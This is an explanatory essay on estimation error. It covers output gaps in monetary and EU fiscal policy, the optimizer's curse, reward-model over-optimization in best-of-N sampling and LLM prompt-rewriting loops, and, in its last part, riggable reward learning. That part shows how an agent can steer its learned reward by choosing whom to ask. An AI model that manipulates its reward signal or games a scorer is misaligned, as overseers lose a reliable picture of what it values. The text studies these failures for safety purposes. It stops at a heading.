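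Setting the wrong rate for a single quarter does limited damage, but errors in estimates of the gap last for years. Suppose the true gap is zero, and keeping it there requires an interest rate 2 points above inflation. A bank that keeps believing the gap is −4 will set the rate too low until inflation has risen enough to offset the error, which happens when 0.5(π − 2) = 2. Inflation therefore settles at 6% instead of 2%. Because the rule gives inflation and the gap equal weight, each point of lasting error in the estimated gap adds one point to inflation.

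Athanasios Orphanides argued that a similar error helps to explain the high American inflation of the 1970s. Productivity growth slowed around 1973, but for some time officials kept estimating potential output from the earlier, faster trend, so the economy seemed to have a lot of slack. The lowest real-time estimate of the output gap in the series that Barbarino and colleagues use for the Federal Reserve is −16.2%, which would lower the rate in Taylor's rule by about 8 percentage points. In Orphanides' account, applying the rule to the figures available at the time gives rates close to those the Federal Reserve set, while applying it to revised figures gives much higher rates and makes the same decisions look careless.

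Taylor objected that serious analysts had stopped trusting the official figures for potential output, which he thought politics had distorted. If so, the figures cannot explain what the Federal Reserve did. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler offered a rival explanation in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (2000). They estimated that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised rates by less than one point for each extra point of expected inflation, so real interest rates fell as expected inflation rose. Orphanides repeated their analysis with the data available at the time and found a response of more than one point, which would suggest that the estimates of potential output were to blame after all.

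Part of the dispute is how soon anyone could have noticed the slowdown. Orphanides and van Norden judged that economists could not reasonably have built a 1973 break into the trend before 1977. By that standard, bad estimates are a much better excuse for policy in 1975 than in 1979. Years of high inflation also suggested that the economy had less slack than the figures indicated.

### When to act on an estimate as if it were true

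It seems natural to respond less to the gap when it is uncertain. Whether this is right depends on how the bank has made its estimate. Suppose the bank wants its action a to match an unknown quantity x, and its loss is the square of the difference. The expected loss is

$$E[(x-a)^2] = (E[x]-a)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(x).$$

The bank's action does not change the variance, so its best choice is a = E[x], the same action it would take if it knew that x equaled its mean. This property is called certainty equivalence. Lars Svensson and Michael Woodford, in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy* (2003), showed that it also holds in economies where people's expectations about future policy affect the present, as long as the public and the bank have the same information. The bank can then make an efficient estimate of the gap before responding to that estimate as strongly as it would to the true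 gap.

The result depends on a quadratic loss and a linear economy whose workings the bank knows. If the bank is unsure how strongly interest rates affect output, a larger rate change makes the outcome more uncertain, so the bank should change rates less. The result also fails for a pass-or-fail rule, where the chance of crossing the limit matters as well as the mean.

A simple rule such as Taylor's usually responds to whatever figure the bank puts into it, which may not be an efficient estimate. If the figure is as noisy as the first reading in the strictness example, the efficient estimate is half the raw figure. Responding to the efficient estimate with a coefficient of 0.5 is then the same as responding to the raw figure with a coefficient of 0.25. So treating the efficient estimate as true and responding less to a noisy gap can be the same policy.

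The statistics that Orphanides and van Norden report imply how much less a bank should have responded to the real-time gap than to the final one. With the Hodrick-Prescott filter, each extra point of real-time gap went with only about 0.43 extra points of final gap, so a bank that wanted a coefficient of 0.5 on the final gap should have used about 0.2 on the real-time one. For the Harvey-Clark model the figure is 0.87, so the bank should have cut its coefficient only slightly, even though the typical revision was almost the same size. It should also have added a constant, because the final gaps were 1.2 points higher on average than the real-time ones. How strongly to respond therefore depends on how much of a high or low reading remains after revision on average, not on the size of the revisions.

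A bank has to guess the amount of noise in advance, and if it guesses too low, it will respond too strongly. It can partly solve this by responding to the change in the gap instead of its level. When the error is nearly the same from one quarter to the next, most of it cancels out in the change. The drawback is that the bank ignores what it knows about the level.

### The effect on budget compliance

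Under the EU rules that applied until 2024, each country had a target for its structural balance. A euro-area country that had not reached its target normally had to improve the balance by 0.5% of GDP a year. If it fell significantly short, the EU could sanction it by requiring a deposit of up to 0.2% of GDP.

Suppose a country has a budget deficit of 3% of GDP, a budget sensitivity of 0.5 to the output gap, and no one-off measures. If its output gap is estimated at −3%, its structural balance is −3 + 1.5 = −1.5% of GDP. If economists later revise the gap to −1%, the structural balance becomes −3 + 0.5 = −2.5%. The government then needs two more years of adjustment at the normal pace, even though it has not spent or borrowed any more.

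Such revisions were common. Zsolt Darvas, in Bruegel's *Uncertainty over output gap and structural-balance estimates remains elevated* (2019), compared estimates made in successive springs. He found that the typical estimate of the structural balance changed by about 0.5% of GDP within a year, as much as the rules normally required a government to improve the balance. Institutions also disagreed with each other at the same time, as their estimates for Italy in 2018 show.

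| Source of the estimate | Output gap (%) | Structural balance (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| International Monetary Fund | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| OECD | about −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Italian government | about −1.5 | −1.4 |

Italy's target was zero, so it missed on every estimate, but the highest and lowest estimates differed by more than a year and a half of normal adjustment. Differences of this size were common. Across 18 countries, the three international institutions' estimates typically spanned 1.7 points for the gap and 1 point for the structural balance.

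Wijsman (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Cyclically Adjusted Budget Rules in the European Union*, measured revisions over a longer interval, from the autumn before a budget year, when the budget is drafted, to the spring after it, when the budget is judged. For the euro-area countries between 2005 and 2016, the average absolute revision to the business-cycle correction was 0.51% of GDP. The average was above 1% for 2008 and 2009, and still between 0.2% and 0.5% in the calmer years.

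The errors may also follow the economic cycle. If economists lower their estimate of potential output during a slump, the output gap looks smaller and the structural balance looks worse. The rules then require more savings when cuts do the most harm. Bruegel recommended abolishing the rules based on the structural balance, partly for this reason.

The Commission's economists had a case for keeping structural targets, which let the deficit grow in a recession and shrink in a boom. A target for the ordinary deficit would not allow this. The EU relied on the ordinary deficit in the early years of the rules, and governments tended to make the economic cycle worse. Wijsman cites an estimate by Eyraud and Wu that the structural balance, despite its errors, is 25% more accurate than the ordinary balance as a measure of a government's fiscal position.

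The Commission could also point out that it had not chosen the method alone. It estimates the components of potential output separately and combines them, using a method that ministers endorsed in 2002, and the member states must agree to any improvement. A common method makes it harder for the Commission or a government to pick an output gap that suits the verdict it wants. This answers the charge of favouritism well, but agreement among governments does not make an estimate more accurate.

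### Effort when the score is partly luck

Wijsman uses game theory to model how revisions might affect a government's effort. The government chooses either a low deficit b₁, which disciplined governments prefer, or a high deficit b₂, which undisciplined governments prefer. The Commission cannot observe the choice, but it receives a signal that is wrong with probability α < ½ and can impose a sanction that reduces the government's payoff by C.

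Suppose the Commission punishes every signal of a high deficit. A government that chooses the high deficit is punished with probability 1 − α, and one that chooses the low deficit with probability α. By holding back, an undisciplined government reduces its expected punishment by (1 − 2α)C. In return it gives up the deficit it wants, at a cost of (b₂ − b₁)². It therefore holds back only if

$$b_2 - b_1 < \sqrt{C(1-2\alpha)}.$$

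If C is 1 and the signal is always right, the threat restrains governments that want a deficit up to 1 point above the low one. If the signal is wrong a quarter of the time, it restrains only those that want a deficit up to 0.71 points above it. As α approaches one half, the threat loses its effect, because a government that keeps to the low deficit becomes almost as likely to be punished as one that doesn't.

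Errors weaken enforcement too. Suppose 90 of 100 governments are disciplined, each type chooses the deficit it prefers, and the signal is wrong one time in ten. The Commission receives a bad signal about 9 disciplined governments and 9 undisciplined ones, so there is an even chance that a government with a bad signal did nothing wrong. If punishing the innocent does enough harm, the Commission will ignore the signal, which benefits undisciplined governments.

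In Wijsman's model, the Commission never imposes sanctions in the outcome where undisciplined governments hold back. But a government that expected this would have no reason to hold back. The conclusion about effort therefore follows only if the Commission commits in advance to acting on the signal.

The data do not clearly support the theory either. Wijsman examined national budget rules in 28 EU countries from 1997 to 2016 and found that stronger rules went with better budget balances, but found no evidence that rules adjusted for the economic cycle worked less well than others. An earlier study by Debrun and colleagues had found that they did work less well, but it used fewer observations and a cruder division of countries into two groups. Neither result settles the question for the EU's own structural-balance rule. Wijsman could not test that rule because all member states were subject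 to it, which left no comparison group. The indices that score the national rules are also imprecise, which could hide a real effect.

### Fixed vintages and corrections

The EU tried to make its verdicts more predictable by fixing which forecasts it used to set each country's required improvement. According to the European Commission, it set the requirement for a given year in the spring of the year before, using its forecasts at that time, and applied the same requirement during the budget year and in the final assessment a year later. A government drafting its 2019 budget, for example, could rely on the requirement set in spring 2018.

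This mattered because the requirement changed in steps. A euro-area country with low debt and growth below potential had to improve its structural balance by 0.5% of GDP if its output gap was −1.4, but did not have to improve it if the gap was −1.6. Without a fixed vintage, a revision of 0.2 points could have added or removed a year's normal adjustment.

The Commission could reopen the requirement in the autumn before the budget year or at the final assessment. It did so if the gap turned out below −3, or if the country had started closer to its target than the forecast suggested. Both exceptions could only ease the requirement.

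The Commission measured the other half of the test, the improvement the government actually achieved, with its latest estimates instead of the fixed vintage, so revisions could change the result. Suppose a government with a sensitivity of 0.5 improves its structural balance by 0.5% of GDP, as required. If the Commission later raises its estimate of that year's gap by 1 point and leaves the previous year's unchanged, the measured improvement falls to zero. A revision that raised both years' gaps equally would not change the measured improvement, but the country would still end up further from its target.

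The rules also allowed for some error. In the final assessment, the Commission treated a country as having reached its target if its structural balance was within a quarter of a point of the target, and added any shortfall to the next year's requirement. This guard band favoured the country being assessed, but it was half the size of a typical one-year revision, so it could not cover most of the uncertainty.

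From 2016 the Commission could also depart from the agreed method when a second estimate, which it called the plausibility tool, gave a very different result. For example, if the agreed method gave a gap of −0.5 and the tool's central estimate was −2.5, with a plausible range from −3.5 to −1.5, the Commission could use its judgement to choose a figure between −2.5 and −0.5. It could do this only when the agreed gap looked too high. Even if the agreed method's errors were equally likely in both directions, correcting only one kind would make the requirements too lenient on average. The adjusted gap could change what a government had to do, but the Commission still measured the government's effort with the agreed method.

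### The 2024 reform

The old rules already contained a second test that relied less on the output gap. It limited the growth of government spending, excluding interest payments, programmes paid for by EU funds and the part of unemployment benefits that varies with the cycle. For a country at its target, spending could grow only as fast as potential output over the medium term, unless the government raised other revenue to pay for the excess. Most of the reform proposals in Wijsman's review recommended relying on such a spending rule, because governments control their spending much more directly than their structural balance.

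In 2024 the EU made net expenditure, a similar measure of spending, the single indicator for its yearly checks. Each government now commits to a net expenditure path in a four- or five-year plan. The Commission records deviations in a control account, where overspending adds to the balance and underspending reduces it. If a country has debt above 60% of GDP and a budget that is not close to balance, the Commission prepares a formal report when the deviation exceeds 0.3% of GDP in one year or 0.6% in total. The yearly verdict no longer depends on the structural balance, so revisions to last year's output gap do not affect it.

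According to Wijsman, Feld and colleagues had earlier proposed a control account that would record revisions of the structural balance as well as breaches of the rule, in the hope that upward and downward revisions would offset each other over time. Christofzik and colleagues calculated how such an account would have behaved and found that, for Spain in 2014, revisions of past balances were larger than the breach measured in real time. The 2024 account avoids this problem by tracking spending rather than the structural balance.

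The main criticism of the new indicator is that it still depends on estimates that vary with the cycle. To calculate net expenditure, officials must estimate how much of the spending on unemployment benefits is due to the cycle and how much revenue a tax change has raised. The path depends on projections of debt and potential growth, and on the structural balance the country should reach by the end of the adjustment. If the Commission overestimates potential growth by half a percentage point a year, and this raises permitted spending growth by the same amount, spending can be about 2% too high after four years without breaching the path. In a country where the government spends half of GDP, this is 1% of GDP, or two years of normal adjustment under the old rules.

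## Why the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint

An AI developer often has several versions of a model and releases the one with the best score. Picking the best score makes it likely that the score will get worse when it is revised. Suppose four versions all give harmful answers at a true rate of 1.2%, and the developer tests each on 880 questions with a perfect grader. Each measured rate is right on average, but the lowest of the four averages about 0.8%. The developer releases that version because it appears to meet the 1% limit, but a repeat test gives 1.2% on average.

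*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. An older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the winner tends to be the one that overestimated it most. Many researchers now use the two names interchangeably.

### Why unbiased estimates still mislead

Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ an unbiased estimate of it, meaning that its error averages zero. Call the option with the highest estimate c (for chosen) and the truly best option b. By definition, V_c is at least as high as V_b, while μ_c is at most as high as μ_b. Therefore

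$$V_c-\mu_c \;\ge\; V_b-\mu_b.$$

The right-hand side averages zero, because b is the same option whatever the estimates turn out to be. The error in the chosen option's estimate must then average at least zero, and it averages more than zero if there is any chance of choosing an inferior option. The estimates are unbiased for each option named in advance, but which option is c depends on the errors.

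When three options are equally good and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. As the true values move apart, the best option gets the highest estimate more often, so the average error shrinks, but slowly. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper gave an average error of 0.22 for true values one standard deviation apart. They raised this to 0.54 in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. At that spacing, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time.

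Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) point out in *Inference on Winners* that selection also makes the usual error bars unreliable. If 16 options are equally good, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the one with the highest estimate contains that option's true value only about 67% of the time.

The size of the expected revision depends on how much of the variation between candidates is real. Suppose the true values of four candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4, both normally distributed. The measured values have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. The highest of four normal draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured value is expected to be about 4.6 points above the candidates' average.

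True differences account for a fifth of the variance in the measured values, since 2²/(2² + 4²) = 0.2. The best guess is therefore that a fifth of any measured lead is real, by the same reasoning that halved the first reading in the strictness example. The winner's true lead averages 0.9 points, and a fresh measurement will lower its score by about 3.7. The table shows how these figures change with the number of candidates and the noise.

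| Candidates | Standard deviation of the error | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Expected revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.9 | −3.7 |
| 16 | 4 | 7.9 | 1.6 | −6.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | −0.5 |

Choosing by the measurement still beats choosing at random, which gives no lead on average. The choice improves with more candidates, although the winner's score then overstates its true value by more. Reducing the error from 4 to 1 takes about 16 times as many test questions, but it brings the true lead close to the 2.1 points that someone who knew the true values would get.

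### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that try to improve their own instructions. In each round, a model reads its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. A program scores them on a selection set of questions. Under the simplest rule, called greedy acceptance, the program keeps the best new version if it scores higher than the current one. The program reuses the same selection set in every round, as most such systems do. Hu and Tang measured the instructions' actual accuracy on another 600 questions that play no part in the selection.

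Hu and Tang wrote down the design and hypotheses of their main study before running it. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving maths word problems (GSM8K). With 16 selection questions, the final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 percentage points above held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations of model and task and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, on Banking77. On that task, selection scores rose by 12.5 points in loops with 16 questions, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

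More selection questions also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. On GSM8K, more questions made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

The loops had few real improvements to find. In earlier runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on the held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites was real, depending on the setting. The worked example uses 20%.

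When most changes are harmful, keeping only those that appear to help makes the overestimate worse. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 4 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The rewrite has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, and when it does, it appears to gain about 2 points on average, so the estimate is about 6 points too high. If all rewrites are like this and each round uses fresh questions, accuracy will drift down even though every accepted change looks like a gain. Hu and Tang identify this as regressional Goodhart, one of the forms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for a high error, even if nobody manipulates the measure.

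Reusing the questions changes this pattern, because if the current instruction won partly by luck, later rewrites must beat its inflated score. With 16 questions, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an earlier winner were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 that Hu and Tang's model predicts for fresh questions. The inflated score blocks some harmful changes but may also block useful ones.

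This may partly explain why stricter acceptance rules did not help. One rule chose the best rewrite on half of the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Another used results from earlier runs to estimate each rewrite's true effect and required the estimate to be positive. With 16 questions, the loops under these rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below greedy acceptance in held-out accuracy, though neither difference was statistically significant. Requiring a statistically significant improvement on the selection set clearly reduced accuracy on TREC, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. Such rules improved single decisions on fresh questions, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but a loop that accepts too few changes also misses the large early gains.

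The gap between measured and real gains also appeared with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and with GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions. When GEPA started from an already good instruction and used 16 questions to choose, the measured gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Hu and Tang did not study agents or coding tasks, and the largest model they used to write instructions had 27 billion parameters, so the gap may be a different size in frontier systems.

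### Best-of-N sampling and reward models

Best-of-N sampling applies the same kind of selection to single answers. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores, but it does so by changing the language model. Both can lead to reward-model over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

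Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the truth and compared its scores with those of the reward model that guided the optimization. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), their main result was that the gap between the two scores widened as the language model moved further from its starting point, under both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

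The optimizer's curse explains why the winning score is too high, but not why quality would fall. In the worked example, going from 4 to 16 candidates raised the winner's true lead. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when more candidates make the choice worse. Rank all the answers a model might give to a prompt by their reward-model score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u. The expected quality of the best of N answers is then

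$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The weight N u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers nearly half the time. A reward model that ranks most answers well but is wrong about the top 1% can therefore pass ordinary accuracy tests and still select poor answers. V(N) can fall only if Q decreases somewhere.

Whether choosing the highest-scoring of N answers keeps improving quality as N grows depends on how common extreme errors are. A very high score could come from a good answer with a large error or from a poor answer with a slightly larger one. If errors follow a normal distribution, the slightly larger error is much rarer, so the score is more likely to have come from the good answer, and quality rises with N towards the best possible. If errors have heavy tails, both errors are about equally likely, so an extreme score gives almost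 no information about quality. As N becomes very large, quality then returns to that of a randomly chosen answer. With Laplace errors, an intermediate case, quality levels off. These results assume that errors are independent of quality. If bad answers have the most variable scores, even normal errors can make the winner worse than a random choice, because the highest scores then come from the worst answers.

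Gui and colleagues found few such failures in practice. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and the top-ranked answers were worse than average only in some code-generation cases. In another test, with up to 256 answers to each maths problem, accuracy with one reward model peaked at 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower at 256, but only when the model scored answers without the question. When the question was included, none of the four reward models showed a statistically supported decline.

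Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found larger failures. They generated up to 512 answers per problem with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and used three small reward models to choose among them. On GSM8K, accuracy eventually fell with all three as the number of answers grew. The results do not necessarily conflict, because testing with 32 answers cannot reveal a fault that matters only with 512. Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

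### Penalties for uncertainty

Yu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means lowering an answer's score when the reward model is likely to be unreliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When an unusual answer arrives, the network predicts badly, and its squared prediction error α measures how unfamiliar the answer is. The program then chooses the answer with the highest adjusted score,

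$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r-\lambda\alpha,$$

where r is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems and then tested it on two harder sets as well, MATH-500 (mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mostly other kinds of reasoning). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the best result at any N in brackets.

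| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 81.1 (82.6) | 80.3 (81.3) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 11.0 (18.5) | 22.1 (22.9) |

The penalty helped on all three tests. But on the two harder ones, the program did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model. The reward model's scores were making the choice worse, and the penalty only partly offset them. Some of the gain may come from formatting. On one problem, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and not in the required format. On another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer that followed the format from 976th place out of 1,000 to first.

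The penalty applies to unfamiliar answers, which are not always wrong. It lowers the score of an original, correct solution and does nothing about a common mistake that the reward model scores highly. Yu and colleagues prove that the method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting where true reward is a linear function of the answer's features. They acknowledge that the proof also needs strong conditions on the reward model, the language model and the predicting network.

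### Limits on optimization

Developers can also limit how far they pursue the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback they usually maximise

$$E[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the model before this training, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the probabilities of their answers have moved apart. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point, where the reward model is more likely to be reliable. Here λ penalises changes in the model's overall behaviour, whereas pessimism penalises individual answers.

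A limit of this kind holds back good changes along with bad ones. Yu and colleagues criticize a similar best-of-N method for this, because it kept quality from falling but rarely beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The right limit also depends on the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model that separates those answers more can do better. A developer therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone how much true improvement to expect from a given amount of training.

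For best-of-N, the limit is a cap on N. Gui and colleagues split a set of answers of known quality in half. They use one half to decide whether a task needs a cap and to choose it, then check the result on the other half. This worked about as well as a rival method that softens the selection on every task. But it needs labelled answers, and it doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, since the winning answer's score overstates its quality even at the best N.

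### Shrinkage and fresh data

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average before comparing options. In the worked example, a candidate with a measured lead of 6 points would get an estimated lead of 1.2. If the assumed spread and noise are right, each shrunken estimate equals the expected true value given the measurements. This holds whichever candidate wins, so the winner's estimate is correct on average.

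If all options have the same noise, shrinkage corrects the winner's score without changing which option wins. When the noise differs, shrinkage can change the choice. Suppose candidate A leads by 6 points with an error of 4, and candidate B leads by 3 with an error of 1. The shrunken leads are 1.2 and 2.4, so B is the better choice. In reinforcement learning, dividing every reward by five while keeping λ fixed has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying λ by five, so uniform shrinkage limits optimization more tightly.

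The weakness of shrinkage is that it requires estimates of the spread and the noise. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in use at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. In Hu and Tang's loops, shrinkage removed most of the average overestimate, but the average error in individual settings still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 too high.

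Scoring on fresh data requires fewer assumptions. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and one from late in the loop on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took a tenth as much testing as the loop itself, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions. The questions also no longer count as fresh data once someone uses them to choose an instruction.

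*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) covers the case where a judge scores each answer several times with random variation. The method chooses a winner using all but one of each answer's scores, evaluates the winner with its remaining score, and repeats this with each score left out in turn. The result is unbiased for a selector that uses one score fewer. Scoring the winner once more is enough to evaluate a selector that uses all the scores.

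Removing the bias can make the estimate noisier. By Shah and Li's formulas, their method has nearly twice the mean squared error of reporting the higher average when two equally good answers have 16 scores each. The method also corrects only for random variation in the judge's scores, so if the judge consistently favors flattering answers, every fresh score will reflect that preference.

Holding data back also leaves less data for finding a good option, as Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) note in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*. They instead calculate the bias and subtract it, which requires detailed knowledge of how the choice was made. A developer can learn from such a correction that the winner is worse than it looked, but the correction doesn't supply a better option. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, therefore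 take the later evaluation into account when making the choice. Their method can give up some expected gain for a better chance that fresh data will confirm an improvement, and the choices most likely to be confirmed stay close to existing practice.

### When both halves of the data share an error

Splitting the data works if the errors in the two halves are independent, but they are not if the same wrong model interprets both halves. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves this with a simple example. In the example, the benefit of a drug rises steadily with the dose, from 0 at no dose to 10 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited data from randomly assigned doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The line explains about 96% of the variation in benefit, so it looks like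 an excellent fit. But an analyst who uses it to choose the best dose will pick a dose of 1 and expect a benefit of 9.95, when the true benefit is 0.

If the analyst chooses the dose using half of the data and evaluates it with a line fitted to the other half, the second line is identical and gives the same false prediction. The error arises because the optimizer has found the small region where the model is badly wrong, not because of random noise. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop is artificial, but models with many inputs have many more places where such errors can occur.

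Shrinkage can cause the same problem. Where data are scarce, statistical models often pull their estimates towards a default. This makes some bad options look better than they are, and an optimizer will select those options. Bastani and colleagues show that this can happen even when the model is flexible enough to represent the truth.

To see how much the option with the best estimate could disappoint in practice, researchers simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate how refugees would have fared elsewhere, still estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published studies of real programmes had estimated gains of 22% to 75%. Of 55 sampled papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven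 decisions, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

Reward models can fail in the same way. People often prefer longer answers, and reward models can learn this preference. If a developer trains two reward models on separate ratings from similar people, both may overrate length. If the developer then chose answers with one model and checked them with the other, both would count extra words as part of the improvement. So although a disagreement between the models would reveal a problem, the developer couldn't rule one out just because they agreed.

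Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating decisions with observed outcomes instead of predicted ones. If an earlier programme assigned refugees to cities at random, an analyst can take the outcomes of those who happened to go to the city the new method recommends for them, and weight them to represent everyone. The estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows the assignment probabilities and has not used the same data to design the method. It is noisy, because with ten equally likely cities the analyst can use only about one refugee in ten. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism with the refugee researchers, one of the teams developed estimates of this kind to establish the gains from its method.

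## When an agent can steer what its reward is estimated to be

An agent that learns its reward from people can change the evidence it learns from by choosing whom to ask, when to ask and what to tell them first. If one answer would make its task easier, the agent benefits from getting that answer. By contrast, a developer who releases the best-scoring of several models gets an inflated estimate without changing any of the scores.

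In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can steer the estimate of its reward. "Online" means that the agent pursues its reward function while still learning it.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The full record of actions and observations is the history, h. A reward-learning process is any rule that assigns a probability, P(R | h), to each possible reward function R once the history is complete. The definition covers both a program that infers a user's wishes from ratings and one that reads its reward function from a note it could have written itself.

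Weighting the reward functions by their probabilities gives the expected reward function:

$$e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R.$$

If two equally likely reward functions pay 10 and 1 for the same outcome, the expected one pays 5.5.

A process is unriggable if the average of e(h) over all possible continuations of the history is the same for every policy, both at the start and at every later point. The agent's choices can affect how much it learns, but they cannot shift the expected result in a direction it prefers. If some policy can shift it, the process is riggable.

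Unriggability means that the martingale condition for efficient estimates holds whatever the agent does next. Since the average final e(h) is the same for every policy, we can use that average as the current estimate without knowing how the agent will act. The new estimate after any next action then equals the current one on average.

A process can pass the ordinary martingale test even when the agent chooses its own reward function. Suppose an agent can pull a lever that sets its reward function, and everyone knows it will. The current estimate already includes the result, so it never drifts. *Reward function learning: the learning process* therefore requires, for a process to be unriggable, that today's estimate equal the expected later one and that this expectation not depend on the agent's policy.

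Uninfluenceability is a stricter property. Let μ be the environment, meaning the rule that determines what the agent observes after each action. The agent starts with prior beliefs about which environment it is in and updates them as it observes more. The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The agent's actions affect how much it learns about μ but do not change μ. Whichever test the agent chooses, its expected belief about μ after the test equals its current belief. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore also unriggable.

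### Choosing which parent to ask

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker function and 1 under the doctor function, whichever parent it asked. The same learning rule can have any of the three properties, depending on what the child believes before asking.

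| Prior belief about the answers | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

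If the parents agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled. If all four combinations are equally likely, the child cannot expect a better answer from one parent than from the other. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the reward function depends on which parent the child asks. The environment is the same either way, so it cannot determine the reward function alone. In the third case, the child can decide the career through the choice of parent.

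Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 5, whatever the child becomes. In the riggable case the child still asks her, because 10 − 5 = 5 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But if either reward function were fixed, asking the mother would leave the child worse off. A child who was going to be a banker anyway would get 10 by asking the father and 5 by asking the mother. A future doctor would get 1 and −4, respectively. Armstrong and colleagues use a penalty of 1, and any penalty below 9 has the same effect.

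They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, in which it is certain to do worse on every possible reward function. In the second row of the table, for example, the child would go to the father if the cost were 5. If a process is riggable, the reward functions can always be replaced, without changing the learning rule, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Whether a particular agent does so depends on how much the reward functions differ in payoff.

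### An unriggable process that the agent still exploits

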